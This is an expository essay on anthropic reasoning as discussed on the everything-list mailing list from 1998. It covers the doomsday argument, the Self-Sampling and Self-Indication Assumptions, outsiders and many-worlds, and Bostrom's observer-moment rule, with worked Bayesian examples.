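# Anthropic reasoning on the everything-list: the doomsday argument, self-sampling and observer-moments

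## The mailing list, the doomsday argument and the two sampling assumptions

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as an observer at a particular place and time. The most disputed example is the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in the order of human births is evidence that fewer humans will ever live than we thought. Philosophers and physicists developed the argument in the 1980s and 1990s. From 1998 it was also a regular topic on the everything-list, a public mailing list where a loose group of programmers, physicists and philosophers debated what a person can infer from being a particular observer at a particular moment.

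Wei Dai started the list. Dai's home page is mostly about cryptography and includes b-money, an early scheme for digital cash. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, a message of 15 January, invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and suggested five questions. What is the set of all possible universes? What probability should I give to being in each of them? Why do we take the future to be more random than the past? Before we have looked at anything, should we expect many observers, perhaps infinitely many? And how should we predict the future, or "postdict" the past? The doomsday argument depends on the answer to the fourth question. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai sent the invitation to the Extropians list, an older forum for enthusiasts of future technology, and opened a first thread on the new list four days later.

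Dai named three papers as a starting point. Max Tegmark, a physicist, proposed that every mathematical structure exists. Juergen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed that every computer program exists and is running. In a post on the day of the announcement, Dai (1998) called the two similar and complementary, with a physicist and a computer scientist each treating the same theme. The third paper, Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), thanks Dai and Hal Finney for comments, so the conversation was older than the list. It is relevant to the other two because, if everything exists, you can learn from observation only where you are in the whole, and the doomsday argument is an inference from that kind of fact.

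Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, took part at times, and Schmidhuber was still contributing occasionally five years on, according to *Existence vs non-existence*, a message of January 2003. Finney, a cryptographic programmer, and Russell Standish, a physicist who ran a computing unit at the University of New South Wales, were regulars. Bruno Marchal (2000) used the list to argue at length, in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, that if minds are computations, physics must follow from the psychology of machines. Jacques Mallah argued against "quantum immortality", the idea that a person always survives in some branch of the universe and so never experiences dying. Standish had independently arrived at a version of that idea. When Mallah eventually wrote up the case against it, Standish (2009), in *Jacques Mallah*, found the paper disappointing.

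### From urns to birth ranks

Suppose one urn holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and another holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and get number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so if you started at even odds, you should now be about 99.999% sure that the left urn is the small one. Nobody disputes this result, and Bostrom offered to bet against anyone who did.

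In the doomsday argument, the urns become two possible human races, one short-lived and one long-lived, and the balls become people numbered in order of birth. Your birth rank is about 60 billion, which is unremarkable if 200 billion humans will ever live but surprisingly low if 200 trillion will. According to the argument, your rank is therefore evidence for the smaller total, just as drawing ball 7 is evidence for the smaller urn.

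According to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter had the idea first but did not publish it, the philosopher John Leslie set it out clearly in print in 1989, and the physicists Richard Gott and Holger Bech Nielsen came up with their own versions.

That chapter also has a worked example. Suppose that only the two totals are possible, 200 billion and 200 trillion, and that from what you know of wars, plagues and asteroids you give the smaller one a probability of 5%. If each rank is equally likely to be yours, the chance of having your particular rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then gives:

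P(smaller total, given your rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

Your starting odds for the smaller total were 1 to 19. Your rank is a thousand times more likely if that total is right, so the odds become 1,000 to 19 in its favor, or about 98%. This shift comes from your rank alone, without any new evidence about wars or asteroids. A different prior would change the final figure but not the direction of the shift. A very confident optimist who began by giving the smaller total one chance in a thousand would end at about 50%.

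Bostrom argues that your birth rank is evidence because it is more improbable on one hypothesis than on the other. This answers a common first reaction, that every birth rank is improbable, so having an improbable one can't mean much. You might have found yourself with rank 5 trillion, which would have refuted the smaller total outright. Your actual rank counts in favor of the smaller total because that hypothesis passed a test it could have failed.

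Gott's version of the doomsday argument leaves out the prior. Gott assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment of its existence. It follows, with 95% confidence, that its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. If there have been 60 billion human births so far, that means between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion are still to come. But *The Doomsday Argument* points out that we usually know more about a thing than its age. Someone whose gang plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use the monument's age to forecast how long it will last. Leslie's version is the one worth debating because it includes the prior.

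### The Self-Sampling Assumption

The weak point is the figure of 1 in 200 billion; Bayes' theorem is not in dispute. Unlike the ball in the urn example, you were not drawn at random. To calculate the likelihoods, you need a rule that treats your position as if it came from a draw. Bostrom named that rule the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which says that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers in your reference class. If the class has N members, and you are equally likely to be any of them, your chance of holding a given rank is 1/N. Both likelihoods were calculated this way, with all humans past and future as the class. Including prehuman apes, or intelligent machines that might one day succeed us, would have changed both the ranks and the totals.

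One reason to accept the rule is a thought experiment of Leslie's, which Bostrom develops as the amnesia chamber. You sit in isolation and have forgotten your birth rank. You think it equally likely that few humans will ever live and that many will. If you then learned that your rank was too high for the "few" hypothesis, you would be certain of "many". So if you learn instead that your rank fits both hypotheses, "few" must become more likely, because it is incoherent to hold that evidence can only push a probability one way. Nobody actually forgets what century it is, but Bostrom answers that it doesn't matter when you got the evidence, only whether you ever took it into account, and most people thinking about the human future never had.

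Dai (1999) gave a cleaner illustration in *reasoning under computational limitations*, posted to the Extropians list in March 1999. In it, you wake up in a universe of 20 people. Ten of them have the numbers 0 to 9, one each. The other ten all have the same number, the 100!-th decimal digit of pi. (100! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100. It has 158 digits, so nobody is going to compute pi that far.) You learn only your own number. What is your best guess at the digit?

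Three people answered within the hour, and all said to guess your own number. Yudkowsky (1999) simply counted the people. Whatever the correct digit is, eleven people hold it and nine hold wrong ones. Finlayson (1999) put the chance of being right at 55%, which is 11/20. Bostrom (1999), replying to Dai, said that the answer follows from the SSA. It does, because 11/20 is your chance of being right only if you treat yourself as a random one of the 20. Yudkowsky added that your own number can be the best guess even when most people hold wrong ones. If only one of four people holds the correct number, keeping your own gives you a one in four chance of being right, while switching to another digit at random gives you one in twelve.

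In a follow-up the next day, Dai (1999) noticed a second assumption, about how likely each digit was to begin with. Suppose your number is 7. You would hold a 7 with probability 11/20 if the digit is 7, and with probability 1/20 if it is anything else. If all ten digits were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the digit is 7 is again 11/20. If you had given 7 only a 1% chance, it is just 10%. Dai left open what it means to call a digit "likely" when the digit is a fixed fact of arithmetic. The doomsday calculation depends on a prior in the same way, but here there isn't even a random event for the prior to describe.

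Dai's puzzle makes the SSA look like common sense, at least where the group is known. Crocker (1999) objected in the same thread that the puzzle is properly specified, while the doomsday argument leaves gaps that different people fill with different assumptions. That seems right. An especially large gap is the number of people, which is 20 in Dai's universe whatever the digit turns out to be, but is what we are trying to infer in the doomsday case.

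### The Self-Indication Assumption

Suppose that your existing at all is also evidence. If 200 trillion humans will live, there are a thousand times as many "slots", in Bostrom's word, for you to have been born into. The Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA, is the rule that you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In its usual form you multiply each hypothesis's prior by the number of observers it implies. (Bostrom's early writings call it the Self-Indication *Axiom*.)

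Here are the earlier figures again, with and without that step. The odds are for the smaller total against the larger.

| Stage | SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 19 (5%) | 1 to 19 (5%) |
| After counting your existence | 1 to 19 (5%) | 1 to 19,000 (about 0.005%) |
| After counting your birth rank | 1,000 to 19 (about 98%) | 1 to 19 (5%) |

The SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by N and the birth rank multiplies it by 1/N, so the two cancel exactly and the prior is unchanged, whatever the numbers. Dennis Dieks noted the effect in 1992, and Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page proved it in 1994. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, revived it as the correct reply to the doomsday argument, according to which the chance of disaster is whatever you would ordinarily have estimated.

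As the middle row of the table shows, somebody who adopts the SIA but forgets the second step will believe that a long human future is almost certain. Bostrom compares this mistake to stopping in the middle of a street, where a bus can hit you, when either side would be safe.

In the amnesia chamber argument, "few" and "many" are equally likely before you learn your rank. A believer in the SIA rejects this, because in the chamber you already know that you exist, and that makes "many" much more likely than "few". Learning your rank then favors "few", as Leslie said, but it only returns you to the probabilities you had from the ordinary evidence.

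Olum illustrates the choice between the rules with two experiments. In both, a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand go into numbered rooms. In the first, the experimenter picks them at random from a huge pool of volunteers that includes you. Finding yourself in a room then makes the group of a thousand about 99% likely, and learning that your room is one of the first ten brings you back to even odds. In the second, the experimenter has promised you a place however the coin lands. Being in a room is then no evidence about the coin, and learning that your room is one of the first ten makes the group of ten about 99% likely. Everyone should agree about both experiments, but they dispute which one resembles being born. Olum says the first, because nothing guaranteed that you in particular would exist. Leslie replies that there was never a pool, because merely possible people do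 not wait anywhere to be picked, and that you could hardly have found yourself not existing.

Dai sided with the SIA and tried to support it with a second pi puzzle. A machine computes the 100!-th digit of pi and creates one person if it is odd, ten if it is even. Under the SIA, finding that you exist raises your probability that the digit is even from 1/2 to 10/11; without the SIA, it stays at 1/2. Bostrom (1999), in a post of 1 April, did not see how this helped to decide the matter, and thought the SIA had problems serious enough to justify rejecting it. Dai (1999) replied that the SIA seemed more obviously true for a digit than for a coin. I think Bostrom has the stronger position on the logic, if not on the intuition, because anyone who rejects the SIA for the coin can reject it for the digit for the same reasons.

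Dai conceded that if any hypothesis with infinitely many observers has a prior above zero, multiplying by the number of observers makes it certain. To avoid this, Dai proposed replacing the number of observers with a measure, which in this literature is the weight given to a universe, a branch or a stretch of experience when such things cannot simply be counted. Dai suggested that one's existence is evidence for a large total measure of "observer-instants", brief time-segments of observers, and explained that total as the fraction of the universe's whole history that consists of observers. Because it is a fraction, the total cannot exceed one. The doomsday argument is still cancelled, at least if humans are the only observers and, on both hypotheses, live equally long and inhabit a universe of the same size, because the ratio between the two totals is still a thousand to one.

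Measure also matters for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch. If one outcome has a 90% chance and the other 10%, both happen, and only a difference in weight can express the difference in probability. If a quantum event decides between the ten people and the thousand, both groups exist on this interpretation. Olum observes that even advocates of the doomsday argument agree that it does not apply in that case. He found it strange that the odds of a catastrophe should depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. The problem was relevant to the everything-list because most members accepted many worlds and were ready to believe that much more exists.

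## The doomsday argument when every universe exists

The urn calculation assumes that only one of two possible human races is real, but most members of the list believed that both are. In January 1999, Dai raised the problem that the argument usually starts from a prior probability that a particular one of two possible universes is real, so it doesn't seem to apply directly to a theory on which every universe exists. Mallah (1999) replied in *effective probability*, a message of 29 January, that the number of universes is irrelevant. If you treat yourself as a random human, the fraction of all human lives that came before yours is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Since population has boomed, the median forecast for how long our species will last is fairly short, with or without other universes.

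Dai also doubted that the random-sample premise can support predictions at all. Dai had told Finney that since he already knew he was Hal Finney, it no longer mattered that he was a random sample of all beings. The premise only helps to explain why he is Finney and not "some bug-eyed alien", which is that Finney has a larger measure (if that is true). Dai compared this to a card game, where the odds of being dealt a hand help explain why you got it but don't help you play once you can see it.

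Finney (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, thought explanations and predictions were closer than that. If the everything hypothesis predicted something new about our universe and the prediction came true, it would be both a prediction and an explanation. Finney also asked what the theory explains when someone is dealt an unlikely hand. It gives the frequency of such hands over many games, but we seem to live only once. Most people are poor, while Finney was educated and rich by world standards, and he asked how being a random selection from all people could explain that. Sampling moments instead of people seemed to Finney to make the problem worse. Dai replied that any explanation of this kind fails for somebody, and took some comfort in not being a mind briefly formed out of bouncing air molecules. Mallah attributed the rest to luck, adding that about a tenth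 of humanity lives in wealthy countries, so the result is not very unlikely.

Mallah's answer to Finney seems adequate, but Dai's card analogy works only if you know the deck. If the dealer might have used either of two decks, your hand is evidence about which, and it is just as good evidence after you look at it. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) describes a similar case. A machine creates one person in cell 1 of a dungeon and tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops, and on heads it creates 99 more people in cells 2 to 100. You step outside and find that your cell is number 1. Under the SSA, being in cell 1 had probability 1 on tails and 1/100 on heads, so tails now has probability 100/101, even though you know exactly where you are.

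Bostrom adds that cosmology needs the premise. If a theory says the universe is so big that every possible observation occurs somewhere, it predicts with certainty that yours occurs, whatever it is, and so does every rival theory that says the same. You can test such theories only by asking what fraction of observers would see what you see. The everything hypothesis needs this kind of test more than any other theory. If Dai were right that the premise can't support new conclusions, the hypothesis could never have the kind of success Finney imagined.

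### Outsiders

Dai's first objection is stronger. Bostrom had already worked on a version of it in 1996, using a thought experiment with four 100-floor buildings. An experimenter puts 303 people to sleep and places them at random in windowless rooms, one person on every floor of three buildings and one on each of the bottom three floors of the fourth. A four-sided die selects a building, and only the people in it wake up. You wake, find a window, and see that you are on floor 2. How likely is it that your building has 100 people in it?

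The naive doomsday calculation starts from the three-in-four chance that the die selected a full building. Your chance of being on floor 2 is 1/100 in a full building and 1/3 in the nearly empty one, so:

P(full building, given floor 2) = (0.75 × 1/100) ÷ (0.75 × 1/100 + 0.25 × 1/3) ≈ 0.08

This leaves out the evidence you got by waking up. Of the 303 sleepers, 300 were in full buildings, so on waking you should have been 99% sure that you were in one. Finding yourself on floor 2 lowers that to 75%, not 8%, because four people slept on a second floor, three of them in full buildings, and the die gave each of the four the same chance of waking. Anyone who believed the 8% figure would risk $10 to win $1 by betting that they were in the nearly empty building, and would lose three times out of four.

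Leslie accepted this answer only if the experimenter repeats the experiment many times. In a single run, the people who would have woken in the other buildings correspond to merely possible humans, who aren't asleep anywhere. Bostrom came to think that, with or without repetition, the doomsday shift requires that there be no *outsiders*, meaning observers who exist whichever of the hypotheses being compared is true. Suppose a universe already has a thousand people, and a coin toss adds either one more or ten more. You learn that you were one of the people added. That is true of about 1% of people if ten were added and about 0.1% if one was, so it favors ten by roughly 10 to 1. If you then learn that you were the first person added, that favors one by 10 to 1, which returns you to even odds. In an otherwise empty universe, everyone was added by the toss, so only the second piece of evidence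 changes the odds.

The requirement comes in degrees. If there are R outsiders in your reference class, your chance of holding a particular early human rank is 1/(R + total humans). The odds in favor of the smaller total therefore go up by a factor of (R + larger total) ÷ (R + smaller total). With the earlier totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, and without the SIA, the results are:

| Outsiders | Factor favoring the smaller total | Probability of the smaller total (prior 5%) |
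|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 98% |
| 2 trillion | 92 | 83% |
| 200 trillion | 2 | 9.5% |
| 20,000 trillion | 1.01 | 5% |

Bostrom's 2001 paper assumes that humans are the only intelligent species, but a note calls this a big concession. The astronomical evidence pointed to an infinite universe, which presumably contains infinitely many intelligent species.

If every universe exists, there are plenty of outsiders. Suppose that in a representative hundred civilizations, 5 end at 200 billion people and 95 at 200 trillion. Each has exactly one person with birth rank 60 billion. Five of those hundred people live in short-lived civilizations, so if you have that rank, your chance of being one of them is 5%, the same as before you thought about your rank. Dai was right about this. Mallah's uniform distribution is correct for all the inhabitants of these civilizations together, but not for people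 who know their rank, since 95 of the hundred people with rank 60 billion are in the first 0.03% of their civilization. Mallah did allow for revising the forecast in light of other information, and here the share of civilizations that are short-lived is enough to determine it.

### Universal doomsday

But nobody knows that share, and our early rank is evidence about it. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) works this out for an ensemble that comes from physics. According to the theory of inflation, our universe expanded extremely fast for a period. In most models, this expansion always continues somewhere and leaves infinite regions like ours behind. According to quantum mechanics, only finitely many distinct histories can occur in a finite region in a finite time. So every possible history, including ours, almost certainly happens infinitely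 often.

You can't get a share by dividing one infinity by another. Dai had made a related point in April 1999, that nobody can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers, because no such distribution exists. Knobe and colleagues get around this by calculating the share within a finite sphere and letting the sphere grow, so that the share approaches a limit.

Suppose you give even odds to two views. On the grim view, 99.99% of civilizations end at 200 billion people and the rest reach 200 trillion. On the hopeful view, half end at 200 billion and half reach 200 trillion. The average civilization then has about 220 billion people on the grim view and about 100 trillion on the hopeful one. Since each civilization has one person at your birth rank, your chance of having that rank is one divided by the average population. Your rank favors the grim view by about 455 to 1. You should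 now be 99.8% sure of the grim view, and your estimate that our own civilization is short-lived should rise from 75% to 99.9%.

Knobe and colleagues call this "universal doomsday", and it makes a full ensemble much less comforting than Dai's objection suggested. The ensemble does change which dangers we should worry about. Our birth rank makes it more likely that solar systems like ours generally form with more asteroids than we think, which would endanger civilizations everywhere. It doesn't raise the chance that a particular asteroid is heading for Earth, because that asteroid would threaten only us. Likewise, we should worry less about a particular nearby star exploding than about supernovas being deadlier than we believe.

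The SIA would cancel this shift too, because a universe full of long-lived civilizations has more observers. Knobe and colleagues leave the SIA aside as controversial, mainly because of Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between their two remaining theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

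The everything-list's ensemble is larger still. If universes with dangerous laws and universes with gentle laws both exist, the inhabitants of each are outsiders in the comparison between them. Your rank then gives you no reason to think you are in a dangerous universe beyond how common each kind of civilization is. It can only be evidence about the share of short-lived civilizations across all universes, weighted by measure. That share would be a fixed mathematical fact we haven't worked out, like the distant digit of pi in Dai's puzzle.

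### Lazy Adam and the many-worlds reply

The SSA leads to its strangest conclusions when there are no outsiders. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people and know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. To spare Adam from hunting, they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which would ordinarily have a one in ten thousand chance of happening. Suppose a child would lead to two billion people in all. Adam and Eve are certain to be among the first two people if the deer comes, but have only a one in a billion chance of being so early if it doesn't. This changes the odds from 9,999 to 1 against the deer coming to about 100,000 to 1 in favor, so by this reasoning Adam can wait for the deer instead of hunting.

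Bostrom argues that this doesn't give Adam magical powers. Adam's resolution is a sign that the deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it doesn't cause the deer to come. We know that billions of people followed Adam, so we can say that the trick would almost certainly have failed if he had tried it. Adam can't reason this way because he doesn't know that we will exist. He is reasonable but wrong, as a few people will be under any probabilistic rule. Even so, Bostrom found the advice to Adam deeply counterintuitive and looked for a version of the SSA that avoids it.

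The effect would disappear if there were outsiders. In a message quoted by Mallah on 1 August 2000, Bostrom imagined a trillion planets, each with an Adam and an Eve trying the trick. The deer turns up on one planet in ten thousand. An Adam who knows this should expect no deer, because he should reason as one of all the people on all the planets. Bostrom's thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), had revived an argument with Mallah from the spring of 1999 about whether the many-worlds interpretation supplies the extra planets.

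In the exchange of April 1999, Bostrom conceded that the many-worlds interpretation could remove the shift if somebody could make its probabilities agree with the SSA, which isn't easy. If quantum mechanics gives an outcome a probability of 2/3, twice as many Adams should see it as don't. If Adam split in two at every measurement, almost all Adams would live near the end of time. Bostrom thought matching the probabilities required infinitely many worlds, but then infinitely many Adams would see the outcome and infinitely many wouldn't, so the SSA couldn't be applied by counting them. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, a later philosophical paper, discusses a related puzzle about whether worlds branch or run side by side from the start.

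Mallah answered that you could weight observers by a measure instead of counting them, but that this adds a postulate and makes many worlds less simple. Mallah preferred to count how many times the physical world carries out each computation, using limits to compare infinities, just as we can say a circle fills π/4 of the square around it. Mallah admitted that the criteria for when a physical system carries out a computation were still unclear.

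By August 2000 Bostrom had accepted weighting by measure and used it to revive the paradox. He argued that an outsider on a branch with tiny measure hardly counts. If Adam doesn't know whether the deer branch has high or low measure, his early position is a reason to think it is high, because his descendants would then have less total measure. Mallah replied that Adam knows from ordinary experience that a deer turns up about 1% of the time, and has no reason to think the laws of nature make the measure of the branches depend on his plans. Mallah added that many other branches existed before that morning, including some where the first man was called Jack, and that their inhabitants are outsiders just like people on distant planets.

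Bostrom was right that some shift remains, but it can be much smaller than in the original story. Let p be the measure of the deer branch, and suppose the other branch leads to N descendants. Weighted by measure, there are N × (1 − p) descendants, so a deer branch with measure p is favored over one with very small measure by a factor of about 1 ÷ (1 − p). Bostrom's example was a 0.1% credence that a deer is near enough to have a 78% chance of passing. The factor is then about 4.5, which raises the credence to roughly 0.45%. Adam can relax only if he gives some credence to the deer branch having almost all the measure, since the factor reaches a million at p = 99.9999%.

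The last exchange was about how definite the deer's position is. Mallah imagined an Adam who had counted about 37 deer in ten years, and said that under the many-worlds interpretation the chance of a deer would hardly vary from day to day, because it is summed over all the branches. Bostrom (2000), in *Fwd*, a message of 19 October, granted that the branches might eventually blur into "a general deer-fog over the whole region". But when the world has only just begun, the deer are still wherever the initial conditions put them. Both were therefore right, Mallah about an Adam with ten years of records and Bostrom about an Adam at the beginning of the world.

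Bostrom also objected that a paradox about rational belief shouldn't disappear just because a particular theory of physics is true. Mallah agreed, and accepted the conclusion. An Adam who knows that there are no other branches, planets or universes *should* expect the deer, but only once, because if he kept trying he would certainly end up with children. To succeed ten times in a row, he would have to threaten to have some 10⁴⁰ descendants. For someone who believes that every universe exists, Adam's situation never arises, so the example is no reason to give up the SSA, but it remains a problem for anyone who wants a rule that works whatever exists. They also disagreed about which observers belong in the reference class, and Mallah wanted to include all of them.

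### The doomsday posts of 2007

The doomsday argument came up again in September 2007, in a thread that Dai (2007) had opened with *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, a post about a puzzle involving copied minds. Another member asked whether our early birth means that a global disaster is about to wipe us out.

Standish answered that "disaster" here just means population decline. Standish thought a fall to a billion people over a couple of centuries, followed by a slower decline, would probably be enough, but hadn't calculated that case. The logic is right, because the argument limits the number of future births, not the number of years. If 140 billion births remain, a steady population of a billion people who live for 80 years would take about 11,000 years to reach that total. Bostrom makes the same point in a note to his 2001 paper and adds that such a decline might itself count as a kind of doomsday.

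Standish also reported that the only earlier time for which the argument predicts a disaster is the golden age of ancient Greece, and that population did fall significantly around 200 BCE. This is weak support because it is a single match, found after the event, and a Greek who had concluded that few people were still to be born would have been badly wrong.

Brent Meeker rejected the argument in one line, because it is "time-translation invariant". He seems to mean that people could have made the same argument in any century. They could have, and the early ones would have been misled. But if every human who ever lives bets that they aren't among the first 5%, then 95% of them win, however long the species lasts. So Meeker's observation doesn't refute the SSA, which allows for some people being misled.

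Günther Greindl, a philosopher of science in Vienna, questioned the sampling assumption itself. He argued that someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million can only say that the win was unlikely and happened anyway. In the same way, you would find yourself here and now whether you were alone in a big universe or surrounded by crowded galaxies, so you can't infer how observers are distributed. The lottery example has the same weakness as Dai's hand of cards, because the winner already knows the odds. If the odds might have been either one in ten or one in ten million, winning would be excellent evidence for one in ten. Standish replied that we know something about the distribution from the record of past births and can use the SSA to infer the future from it, but that assumes the rule Greindl was questioning. A better reply, from cosmology, is that someone who refuses to reason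 this way at all can't test any theory on which every observation occurs somewhere.

Jesse Mazer accepted the argument's sampling assumption but questioned whether we know our birth rank. Mazer suggested that we may already live in a vast future civilization that runs detailed simulations of its own past, with a significant fraction of its inhabitants living in them. We could then be typical observers and still be wrong about how many people came before us. Mazer also imagined that one uploaded mind could absorb another only by reliving its whole life. A third mind that absorbed the second would have to relive the first life too, so later minds would repeatedly experience the lives of the earliest uploads. Mazer called this idea "pretty farfetched" and proposed it partly to answer the doomsday argument about a single person's lifespan.

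The simulation reply weakens the doomsday argument. If one person in ten in the larger of the usual two populations lives in a simulation of early history, the evidence that you are among the first 200 billion people is only about ten times more likely on the smaller total, instead of a thousand times. A 5% prior for the smaller total then rises to about 34% instead of 98%. But this result depends on the fraction of simulated people, and Mazer had no evidence for that fraction. If it is one in ten thousand, the simulations make almost no difference.

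## Observer-moments and the choice of reference class

Mallah wanted every observer in the reference class, but that leaves open whether to count observers or moments of experience. Under the SSA, someone who lives to ninety and someone who dies at nine each count once. In January 1999 Finney found the alternative, counting moments, baffling. If he was a random sample from all "observer-instants", he seemed to have to imagine his consciousness spending an instant in Hal Finney in 1999, then jumping back to a slave in ancient Rome, then moving on to an alien. He also imagined spending half his days with a big brain that had extra measure, and asked whether he should be puzzled on the other days to find himself in the small one. Mallah replied that nothing jumps. He said you have a higher chance beforehand of finding yourself on a big-brain day, but the small-brain days also happen and feel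 no different.

Four months later Finney seems to have proposed the idea himself, in a post of 18 May 1999 that suggested distinguishing a "Strong Self-Sampling Assumption", which applies to observer-instants instead of observers. The archived copy has lost the sender's name, but Finney almost certainly wrote it. Bostrom can't have, because the post discusses him in the third person, and two weeks later Dai mentioned the Strong SSA "as defined by Hal and Nick" in a message that Finney then answered.

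The post objects to the word "observer" because it brings in personal identity. The SSA treats your whole life as a single draw, which assumes that you are the same observer today as yesterday. The strong version treats each moment as a new draw. Your present moment includes memories of earlier ones, but it need not be as probable as they were. Suppose you sit on a bomb and press the button, and it doesn't go off. On the many-worlds interpretation, you survive only in the branches where the bomb failed, so your present moment may be much less probable than the one before you pressed the button. Or suppose you step into a machine that makes 100 indistinguishable copies of you. Until the copies begin to diverge, your present moment may be much more probable than the one before you stepped in.

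Bostrom's thesis, finished in June 2000, contains a rule with the same name. Neither the passage that introduces it nor the matching chapter of the book, *Observation Selection Theory* (2002), mentions the post, although Bostrom thanks Finney in the thesis's acknowledgements. Dai's phrase suggests that Bostrom had some part in the idea by June 1999, but doesn't show what it was. Standish credited the idea to the thesis.

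### Mr. Amnesiac

In the book's version, the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA) is that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Bostrom's first example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and then dies. He can't remember anything for long, but posters in both rooms explain the set-up. How confident should he be that he is in Room 1?

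The SSA doesn't determine the probability that he is in Room 1, because he is the only observer. The SSSA gives 2/3, because two-thirds of his moments are in Room 1. If he had to bet on his location every five minutes, he would make 24 of his 36 bets in Room 1, so fair odds would be 2 to 1 in favor of Room 1. The answer is the same if two people with amnesia occupy the rooms, one in Room 1 for two hours and the other in Room 2 for one.

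Observer-moments can last five seconds or five minutes, as long as they are all equally long. Bostrom suggests measuring them in subjective time, so that a mind running on a computer at double speed has twice as many moments per second. He also wonders whether clearer or more intense moments should count for more. If so, someone who spends an unusual amount of time on anthropic reasoning might take that as private evidence that such moments have extra weight.

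### The incubator

The Mr. Amnesiac case is uncontroversial because the number of observer-moments is fixed. The doomsday argument compares hypotheses on which different numbers of people exist, and Bostrom's simplest model of that is the incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded one. Everyone knows the set-up and spends an hour in the dark, unable to see their beard, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. If each person has one observer-moment per hour, there are four on heads and two on tails.

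The lights come on and you see a black beard. What is the probability of heads?

Bostrom's general formula takes every possible observer-moment that fits your evidence. It gives each one the prior probability of its world, divided by the number of moments in that world that belong to its reference class. The probability of a hypothesis is its share of the total. If all moments are in one class, the calculation is:

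P(heads, given a black beard) = (0.5 ÷ 4) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5 ÷ 2) = 1/3

The doomsday argument has the same structure. The person with the black beard exists whichever way the coin lands, like a human with an early birth rank. The person with the white beard is like the trillions who will live only if humanity lasts, and learning that you aren't one of them lowers the probability that they will exist.

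Now divide the moments by what people know. Put the moments in the dark in one class, the moment of knowing that your beard is black in a second, and the moment of knowing that it is white in a third. The second class has exactly one member on heads and one on tails:

P(heads, given a black beard) = (0.5 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 1) = 1/2

The shift has gone. The SIA also gives 1/2 at this point, but it gets there differently, as the probabilities of heads show:

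| Rule | In the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSSA, one class | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SSSA, split classes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA with SIA | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies to the real doomsday argument. People born after the first 200 billion will know that the smaller total was wrong. If that knowledge puts them in a different class from ours, then everyone in our class is early under either hypothesis, and being early is no evidence for a short future. Separating the classes in this way also means that Adam has no reason to expect the deer.

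### Is the split principled?

Bostrom needs an answer to an obvious objection. In the dark, you should think that *if* your beard is black, the probability of heads is 1/3. (Half the people in the dark have black beards if the coin landed heads, and all of them do if it landed tails, so this holds whichever reference classes you use.) Then the lights come on, you learn that your beard is black, and you say 1/2. But normally, when you learn something, you should adopt the probability you had already assigned conditional on it, which here is 1/3.

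Bostrom's defense is that you have also lost information. In the dark you knew "this is a moment at which I don't know my beard color", and that is no longer true. Even the sentence "this observer-moment has a black beard" now refers to a different moment. You haven't simply added a beard color to the old evidence, so the usual rule doesn't apply.

This explains the change of mind, but the change can still lose you money. In the dark, you would pay 67 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on tails, with a refund if your beard turns out to be white. An hour later, having seen that your beard is black, you would sell the ticket for 50 cents, losing 17 cents however the coin landed. A bookmaker who knew no more about the coin than you did could have planned this. Neither of the other two rules in the table has this problem.

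It's also hard to say when to split. The simplest policy would be to include only moments that feel exactly like your present one. Finney and Dai discussed such a class in June 1999. Dai had asked the program Mathematica for the value of pi and read "3.14159". He argued that even trusting the display depends on the SSSA, because you need to know how likely you'd be to read those digits if pi began differently. Finney (in a post of 4 June whose sender's name is also missing) preferred to count only observers in identical mental states. Dai pointed out that they would then all be making the same observation. Finney saw no problem with that. But if the universe is so big that somebody reads "3.14159" by accident even if pi is something else, everyone in the class reads it either way, so the display is no evidence about pi.

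Bostrom proved the general version of this result and rejected the minimal class because of it. He illustrates it with three rooms and two equally likely theories. On the first theory, two rooms contain people with black beards and one contains a person with a white beard. On the second, the numbers are reversed. You see that your beard is black. The probability of the first theory should rise to 2/3, but it stays at 1/2 if your reference class contains only people with black beards. Cosmologists would be in the same position if their reference class excluded observers who measure a different temperature for the cosmic background radiation.

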